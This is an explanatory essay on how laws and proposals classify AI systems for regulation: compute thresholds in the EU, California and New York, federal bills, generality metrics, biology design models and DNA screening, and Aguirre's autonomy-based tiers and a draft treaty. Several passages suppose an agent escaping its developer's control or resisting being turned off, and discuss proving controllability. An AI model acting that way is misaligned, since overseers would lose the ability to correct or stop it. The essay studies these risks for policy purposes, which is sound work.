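The Commission gives language special treatment because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but their output can still serve many purposes.

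The test is only indicative. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks well is not a general-purpose model, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it has a wide range of abilities.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Generates language, or images or video from text? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
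| Trained on text, but unable to do many tasks | 10²² | Yes | No |
| Turns speech into text | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Writes songs from lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The speech model has ten times the required compute and produces text, so it meets the indicative test, and only the exception for narrow models exempts it from the rules. The chess and weather models fail the test because they produce moves and forecasts, which the test doesn't cover. Their narrow range of tasks confirms the result. Both would still fall outside the rules if developers trained them with a thousand times more compute.

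### AlphaFold and an agent under the EU test

AlphaFold 2 falls well short of the compute threshold. DeepMind trained it on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days, or 950,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at most. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the total was

64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 950,000 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about 3% of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 3 took roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, still less than half. Both versions also fail the other part of the test, because they produce the positions of atoms. AlphaFold would therefore remain outside these rules even if DeepMind trained a far larger version, as long as it only predicted structures.

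The test applies only indirectly to a language-model agent, because it classifies the model and not the agent. The model inside a current agent such as Claude Code easily passes, so its developer has the duties described above. The agent's scaffolding, accounts and spending limits don't affect the classification. A town council could use one model to draft replies about parking permits for a clerk to approve, and the same model to pay refunds by itself. The model's developer would have the same duties in both cases. The rules on intended use still apply to what the council builds.

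### The 10²⁵ presumption

The Act adds heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most capable models. They could seriously harm public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example, and the harm could spread through the many products that depend on them. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply even if a model is open source.

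A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

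The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the model scores well below the leaders on benchmarks. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because safeguards are part of what the law requires.

Because the standard is relative to the most advanced models, it becomes harder to meet as the field improves. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was the leading model when it came out in 2023. A new model with GPT-4's abilities would now be far behind the leaders, so its developer would have a good case for rebutting the presumption, even though the model could do the same harm as GPT-4 could in 2023.

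The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. The factors the Act lists for this decision include how many tasks the model can do without further training, its level of autonomy, the tools it can access and how many people use it. Autonomy therefore plays a small part in the EU's rules for models. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it could not use this power on a chess model, or even on a dangerous narrow model.

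### Frontier models in California and New York

American lawmakers mostly regulate "frontier models", the most advanced ones. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers a model only if its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for "generality of output" and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Training, including any later fine-tuning, must also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

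The threshold is ten times the EU's, and the first three conditions exclude narrow systems of any size. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some cheaper models trained to imitate one of these. Unlike California's law, it did not require a model to be general, so a large enough weather model could have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the requirement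 that a model be general. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

A compute threshold without a generality condition is easier to apply, because nobody has to argue about what counts as a wide range of tasks. Thresholds with and without the condition have so far given the same result for chess engines and route planners, since no company has had a reason to use 10²⁶ operations to train one. They could give different results for a very large scientific model.

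### Federal proposals

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The original FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July 2026. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has since produced a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His statement, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as a way to oversee the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development.

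The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise "real guardrails on frontier models" but do not define "frontier models."

| Proposal | Main powers | Could it cover a narrow system? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards | Unlikely, given its focus on the most advanced models |
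| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Unlikely, unless compute alone decides which models count as advanced |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal safety standards | Unlikely, unless "frontier" includes large specialised models |

These answers are inferences from how the sponsors describe their aims, and the final definitions could change them. The definition matters most in the MONITOR Act, because under a licensing law, a weather service whose new forecasting model was wrongly classified could not release it until a regulator approved it. A reporting law would only add some paperwork.

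The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is the most obvious such input, so a compute threshold that now only determines which companies have duties could become a limit on what they may build.

The executive branch has blurred the terminology. On 29 September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the same duties apply to a program as before. But the new label covers both a system that sorts post and the most capable general-purpose agent. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which neither of these systems has to be. Readers of an agency's document will need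 other details to tell what kind of system it concerns.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Lawmakers chose compute partly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold also leaves out most small companies without anyone having to examine them. However, the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and recent figures support that description.

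*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that outside estimates have typically been too high. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

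Nesov's point affects what the figures mean for California's law. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer and has to publish its safety plan. But the law requires a transparency report only for new models above the threshold. Anthropic could release one of the world's best models without publishing that report if the model was below the threshold.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could, by itself, miss some highly capable models. McCandlish says the threshold has already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than most competitors',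 because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

Better training methods steadily lower the compute a given ability requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would need 10²⁵ in about 27 months, by early 2029. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the later model.

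The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has the opposite worry. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is also plausible, since chips get cheaper and more start-ups will be able to afford that much compute. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover small companies while still missing some dangerous models. Limiting the duties to developers above a certain revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties, would address much of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

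The thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses to reason about problems after training, although longer reasoning often lets it solve harder ones. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended using compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide what safeguards they need. The EU's rebuttable presumption is fairly close to this. California's threshold is more rigid in one sense, because no regulator can add a model that falls just below it.

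Some developers now propose a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. This is the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. In effect, its uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words.

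Unlike compute, perplexity measures a result of training, so it would reflect improvements in training methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to set limits based partly on perplexity and to exceed each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on perplexity could push companies to do more of their training in that later stage. Perplexity on ordinary text also has no meaning for AlphaFold or a chess engine, so it can rank language models but not distinguish them from narrow systems.

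### Counting tasks

Regulators could instead try to measure generality itself. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) examines four ways to do this, all based on distinct tasks. A regulator could count the tasks a system can do, check how well it does them, see how easily it learns new ones, or look for abilities its developers never trained it to have.

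If a regulator measures generality by counting the tasks a model can do, the result depends on how finely it divides them. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages does one task if all translation counts as one, but 100 × 99 = 9,900 if each direction counts separately, which is probably more than anyone would list for a human office worker. The other approaches have similar problems. A regulator that measures how easily a model learns new tasks has to decide how much extra training to allow, because with enough of it a developer could adapt almost any neural network to a different task.

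*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates a system's breadth from its overall ability by looking at which tasks it fails. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, with ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task in the five easiest levels and none in the others. Another solves five tasks at every level. Both score 50, but the first is more general because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty. The second solves some very hard tasks and fails some very easy ones, as one would expect of a specialist.

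Under this approach a weak system can be general and a strong one can be narrow, which matches how people use the words. The result still depends on which tasks are chosen and who rates their difficulty. If all 100 tasks came from biology, a specialised biology model could look very general.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes classifying models by their performance across a range of cognitive abilities. The Commission says that it may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models, and that it is looking for measures that small companies could apply fairly easily. That condition is hard to meet, because a careful test of many abilities could take weeks and would need updating as models improved, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in an afternoon.

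### Biology models that no threshold covers

Even a perfect measure of generality would miss some dangerous systems. Biologists use specialised models to design proteins, small molecules and whole genomes, mostly for medicines, enzymes and crops. Some of the same abilities could help someone cause an outbreak or make a toxin.

Evo 2, released in February 2025 by the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is one of the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula above gives 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. But Evo 2 probably fails the indicative test because it produces genetic sequences. Although these are strings of letters, a person can't use them to hold a conversation or reason about the law.

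A regulator would have a weak case for bringing Evo 2 under the exception for models that turn out to be general. The model can both predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences, but all of its tasks concern genetics. Its training compute is about one-fiftieth of the threshold in California and New York.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to report how they performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Evo 2 would have exceeded this lower threshold, as would ESM3, a 2024 protein model that its developers say took about 10²⁴ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

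The lower threshold made sense because biology models need less compute than language models, but compute is probably an even worse guide to danger in biology. A model of plant genomes could exceed 10²³ and pose almost no threat, while many specialised design tools fall far below it. The threshold also fitted poorly with the order's general definition of covered models, because few biology models have the broad training data and wide range of uses that the definition required.

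Whether the law covers these models is a separate question from how dangerous they are. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could design fairly simple biological structures, such as individual molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used genome models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. They based their designs on a known virus and tested them in a laboratory, so their work was still short of designing a virus from scratch. But it suggests that such assessments can become dated within a year.

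The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 57 leading tools one by one and put 13 in its highest category of concern. The 23% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from this index. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and run them. In a separate survey published in January 2025, Epoch AI found that only about 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards against misuse. Evo 2 is an exception because its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

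These ratings describe what a tool might contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. Turning a design into something dangerous still takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials. General-purpose models could reduce the skill needed by explaining methods and answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those models are large and general enough for the new laws to cover, but the specialised tools an expert might prefer are not.

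### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also act at the point where a digital design becomes physical. Researchers usually order custom DNA from a company, which can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the design came from Evo 2, a general-purpose agent or a biologist working without AI, so nobody has to decide how general the software was.

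Many companies have screened orders voluntarily since the late 2000s. In 2024, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the White House missed that deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of its Biotech Act. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

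AI design tools also make the comparison harder, since a new protein may resemble nothing on the list. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that some screening programs missed many redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Before publishing, the researchers worked privately with the programs' developers on a fix. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The software will need further updates as design tools improve, and it covers only threats that somebody has to build from DNA. For toxic chemicals, governments rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention and on controls over who can buy the ingredients.

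## Proposals to sort by autonomy, generality and capability together

A system's intended use and training compute don't show how much it can do without a person. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wants regulators to consider three properties together: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at tasks). The initials spell AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from systems strong in all three.

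The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its scheme in February 2025 in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. A month later, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set out a longer version with somewhat less strict requirements.

### The five tiers

The scheme rates autonomy, generality and intelligence as strong or weak. Autonomy is strong if a system can do multi-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as self-driving cars and financial trading bots can. Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this standard, but AlphaFold and self-driving cars do not. Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold meets this standard,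 but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties determines the tier, except that the top tier depends on compute.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment: institute | Before deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including deliberate attacks on the system | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
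| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level | Approved safety case showing the same, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Certified formal proof that the system meets its specification, including controllability, a permanent kill switch and resistance to misuse | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm and similar properties, plus alignment with human values |
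| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second to run | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned | Banned |

The limit on running speed equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at full speed.

The institute models Tier 2 on nuclear power. It says American plants may operate only if a study puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Nobody could establish that by testing alone, since by the rule of three it would take about 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown. Engineers instead calculate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but they have no comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

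Aguirre expects such regulation to take years, so the essay also proposes a quicker change to liability law. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. American law already treats explosives and some other hazardous materials similarly. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used little enough compute.

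### Where familiar systems would fall

The institute itself puts AlphaFold in Tier 1. The other placements below are estimates based on its definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner (estimate) | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Chess engine (estimate) | Weak, unless playing a whole game counts | Weak | Strong | 1 or 2 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
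| Self-driving taxi (estimate) | Strong | Weak | Strong if it matches expert drivers | 1 or 2 |
| General-purpose agent of late 2026 (estimate) | Strong | Strong | Probably strong | 3 |

The route planner falls in Tier 1 because it finds short routes better than any person. A pocket calculator would also qualify, for its arithmetic, if it counted as AI. Aguirre limits "AI" to systems that learn from data. This excludes a planner that only runs Dijkstra's algorithm but includes a map service that predicts traffic. Under the institute's version, every country where people use that service would have to audit it, while Aguirre's version would let authorities skip the audit if the risk was low.

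A biology model such as Evo 2 could also be in Tier 1. Auditors would then at least examine it, which the current compute thresholds don't require. But the tier alone would give them no reason to examine it more closely than a mapping tool.

The institute's ratings are uncertain. For example, it rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts MuZero in Tier 2 with OpenAI's o3, a model that answers doctoral-level science questions. But DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game, so it hardly fits the definition of generality.

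The taxi's tier depends on how well it drives. The institute says AI tools could save millions of lives a year on the roads, which would require them to drive better than most people. A taxi that drove that well would probably be in Tier 2, and its developer would have to register before training it.

These proposals would affect general-purpose agents most. The institute rated o3 as general and intelligent in early 2025, and newer models are more capable. Connecting one to a browser and a bank account also makes it autonomous, which gives it all three properties. Newer models would count as strong even though the best of them still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees, because the institute counted o3 as strong and o3 would have done worse.

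A company could then sell a product like Muse or Claude Code only with a formal proof that it was controllable, including proof that it would never resist being turned off. No verifier can yet handle a whole language model, even a small one, so the institute's version would in effect ban these products.

The institute answers that AI systems may soon write conventional programs together with proofs about them, so nobody would have to deploy an unverifiable network. Aguirre calls this "a very ambitious program" that so far works for short programs and simple properties. Language models have since become good at writing proofs, which helps, but someone still has to state the property mathematically. This is easy for a spending limit and much harder for "never resists being turned off".

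### Narrow AI in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity that Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its former name. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

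The researchers would prefer to limit training based on what the finished system could do. Nobody can reliably predict that in advance, so they set limits on compute instead, far below those in current laws. The last column shows what would happen if someone retrained a familiar model.

| Training compute | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | AlphaFold 2 |
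| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, which may use only listed techniques | AlphaFold 3 |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Evo 2, GPT-4 |

The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Companies would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but it would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

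A technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other activities that its director considered safe. It could allow training above the ban threshold, or treat training in the middle band as approved by default, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. AlphaFold 3 would be a good candidate for an exception. Evo 2 would be a harder case, because it might help design both medicines and pathogens.

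The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. But it restricts work on better AI chips and on more efficient ways to train general-purpose systems. These restrictions would also slow some work on narrow AI, since a faster chip helps a protein model as much as a chatbot. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition.

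These thresholds do not take autonomy into account. Companies could keep running existing models, and presumably agents built on them. This is because the researchers judged in August 2025, more than a year ago, that running those models would not obviously help anyone create superintelligence. If a model could help someone do that, they say, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

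### What the superintelligence statement covers

The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public clearly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Its introduction says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but does not define a tool or propose rules for one.

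The ban would apply only to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would not affect AlphaFold, but neither would it affect a very capable general agent that fell short of that threshold. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also describes leading figures as wanting controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

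The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says there that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A signature is therefore weak evidence of support for the tiers or the treaty. The treaty would reach much further than many signatories may have had in mind, because 50 to 100 models had already passed its 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025.

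### The case for regulating uses instead

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should usually make rules about the uses and effects of AI, whatever the technology. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. A children's story it writes may contain unsuitable content, a legal brief may cite invented cases, and computer code may have security holes. A rule for the model itself has to leave out the details that make each use risky.

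They also warn that technical criteria cover the wrong systems. A compute threshold can miss a bot that spreads misinformation but uses little compute, and it can catch a harmless climate model. Companies can also avoid the rule by changing their methods while still producing the same result.

Their example is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis. They expose plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the plants with useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls products designed to dodge a rule "perverse innovations".

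Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the EU wrote its rules, and lawmakers deliberately exempted the older methods because of that long record. Even so, the comparison shows that a rule based on method can treat similar products very differently.

Wang and colleagues would accept technical criteria as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules based on use are demonstrably impractical.
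- The harm is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They think nuclear safety meets the first condition, because a meltdown is too serious and irreversible for regulators to wait and see. For the second, they suggest requiring image generators to block fake intimate pictures of real people, a harm that is well documented and takes seconds to commit. Bans on facial recognition illustrate the third, since supporters believe the threat to privacy outweighs the gains in security.

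Tier 3 arguably meets the first condition. If an agent escaped its developer's control, the cause would not be a particular use that regulators could have restricted. Wang and colleagues themselves name loss of control as a possible catastrophe that may justify acting in advance, though how plausible it is remains disputed. The third condition depends on the losses a ban would cause. Tier 1 has a much weaker case, because the dangers of a map service or a protein predictor mostly arise in known uses, which ordinary safety and medical law can cover.

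The tiers also leave out some harms that use-based rules cover. Suppose a program ranks job applicants less accurately than an experienced recruiter. It is weak in all three properties, so it goes in Tier 0, which carries no duties. If its developer improved it until it matched the recruiter, it would move up to Tier 1. The EU would treat both versions as high-risk.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre says that existing law should also be applied and extended where automation is inappropriate, as it may be in court decisions. The tiers would therefore add to use-based rules, which removes much of the disagreement over narrow systems. The two approaches still differ on general agents, because a use-based regulator would ask what each customer does with the agent, while Aguirre would ask whether anyone should have built it.

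### Why Leicht thinks agents are not products

The institute wants governments to require AI companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, as makers of cars, medicines or sandwiches must. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that this model will fail for general agents. Much of the argument also counts against rules based on use.

Leicht begins by arguing that the knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor could also help a criminal, and that a developer can't easily remove the harmful use without losing the helpful one. Liability law does not set the benefits to a million pupils against the harm to one victim. Each group of regulators and campaigners sees only its own part, such as scams, jobs or disease, and asks for its own restriction, while nobody argues for the benefits that the restrictions might together prevent.

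This is partly overstated. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy despite its severe side effects because they weigh those effects against the disease. But they do so for a particular illness and group of patients, and a general agent has no single use for which to weigh benefits against harms.

The second problem is that autonomy makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. The maker is usually responsible if a product works as advertised and still hurts someone, and the customer is responsible if they misuse it. But an agent may have vague instructions, work for several people at once or do something that none of them wanted. Leicht follows the policy writer Dean Ball in arguing that strict liability could halt deployment, because even a careful developer cannot predict an agent's actions in detail. Aguirre sees deterrence as the purpose of strict liability, and hopes companies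 will decide not to build systems that combine autonomy, generality and capability until they can make them trustworthy.

Leicht also points to harms that no single product causes. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, a safety review of the first iPhone would not have revealed it, because the effect would have come from millions of phones and many apps together. Rules that apply when a company sells a product also do not cover a model that the company uses only internally, even though that model might escape control too. The tiers partly address the problem of internal use, because developers would need approval before training a Tier 3 system, and the compute cap would apply whether or not they planned to sell the model.

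Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and who controls the data, chips and models. Leicht favours transparency rules and more work on controlling AI systems, and accepts that some preventable scams and job losses would follow. That is a large concession and probably larger than necessary, because a government can require a recruitment firm to test its software for bias without delaying the rest of the technology.

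### Who would measure autonomy

In its definition, the institute does not specify how many steps make a task long or how much oversight is "significant". On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both graded A.3 for autonomy. Starting "strong" autonomy at A.3 would therefore include a program that plays a board game, but raising the threshold to A.4 would exclude both that program and the early language-model agent.

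Aguirre's wording also covers systems that "can easily be made to perform" long tasks on their own. Otherwise, a company could keep a chatbot out of Tier 3 by releasing it without scaffolding and letting customers add it. But scaffolding is easy to add to almost any capable language model, so the wording could move most of them from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

Aguirre would put the burden of proof on developers. A company that wanted lighter liability would explain in a safety case why its system was narrow, weak or passive, and a government agency or accredited auditor would decide whether it qualified. Groups of companies would write the detailed definitions with non-profits and government agencies, so companies would have a large say in the terms that determine their own liability.

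### Building just below a line

Suppose a travel agent program stops every ten steps and asks its user to press "continue". If that counted as significant oversight, the program would drop from Tier 3 to Tier 2 and no longer need a formal proof.

Aguirre wants companies to build systems that fall below the line, and the lighter duties there are meant to reward safer designs. This works only if the design limits what the system can do. A cap on payments limits the system even when people press an approval button out of habit. To count as passive in Aguirre's liability scheme, a system must have very little ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest changes. An auditor could reasonably find that the travel program isn't passive, since removing its button would take minutes.

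Aguirre also tries to stop developers from getting around the compute cap. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. If training the large model took 10²⁷ FLOP and training the small one took 10²⁴, the small model's total would include both and exceed the cap. However, a developer could train several versions, have people choose the best, and leave out the compute used to train the rejected ones.

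The exemption for low compute has a bigger weakness. Aguirre suggests setting it at least ten times below the caps, which means 10²⁶ FLOP or less for training. By Kaplan's figures, if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, many of the Claude models released in 2026 could qualify on training compute however general or autonomous they were, though they would also have to stay below a limit on running speed. Aguirre says that better algorithms may require lower caps, and some of the Claude models' totals could be higher if they counted the models that produced their training data.

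### What a ban would cost

The institute says that AI tools built for specific problems can provide almost all the benefits people expect from AGI. Its best example, AlphaFold, is a strong one. It is less clear that narrow systems could replace general agents in work that spans many fields, such as running a research project from the first reading to the final report.

Aguirre more candidly admits that cures for disease would take longer, which he calls "a real cost." The treaty proposal also lists lost AI capabilities among the drawbacks. Aguirre replies that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards if people wait until AGI is safe, whereas a disaster could be permanent. However, people who are already seriously ill may not live long enough to benefit.

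Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how many deaths it would cause and how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. If a delay caused 500,000 deaths because treatments arrived later, it would have to cut that risk by more than about 0.006 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, given a population of 8 billion. But about 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent nearly all those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to about 300 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by almost 4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and believes a delay would remove most of the risk should favour waiting in both cases, but someone who puts the risk at 1% should not favour it in the second.

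### How far "tool" can stretch

For Karnofsky, a tool reports its results and leaves the action to a person. But the institute defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control with a level of assurance that matches its tier. This definition can include a self-driving taxi, or a Tier 3 agent with the required proof.

The institute's definition nearly guarantees that tools are controllable, since an AI system that nobody could control would not count as a tool. It leaves open whether anyone can build a powerful general assistant that qualifies. Aguirre includes smart "oracles" that only answer questions, general systems at about human level, and combinations of programs that are highly capable together but that people can monitor. This covers more than readers may expect if they associate "AI tools" with systems like AlphaFold.

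Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw, which can cause harm but has no will of its own, unlike a pet tiger. For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee that includes a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. This demanding standard keeps the label from being only a marketing term, but an obedient assistant could still help its user build a weapon or a less obedient AI. Aguirre would address that with safeguards and strict limits on which powerful models developers may release for anyone to download and modify.

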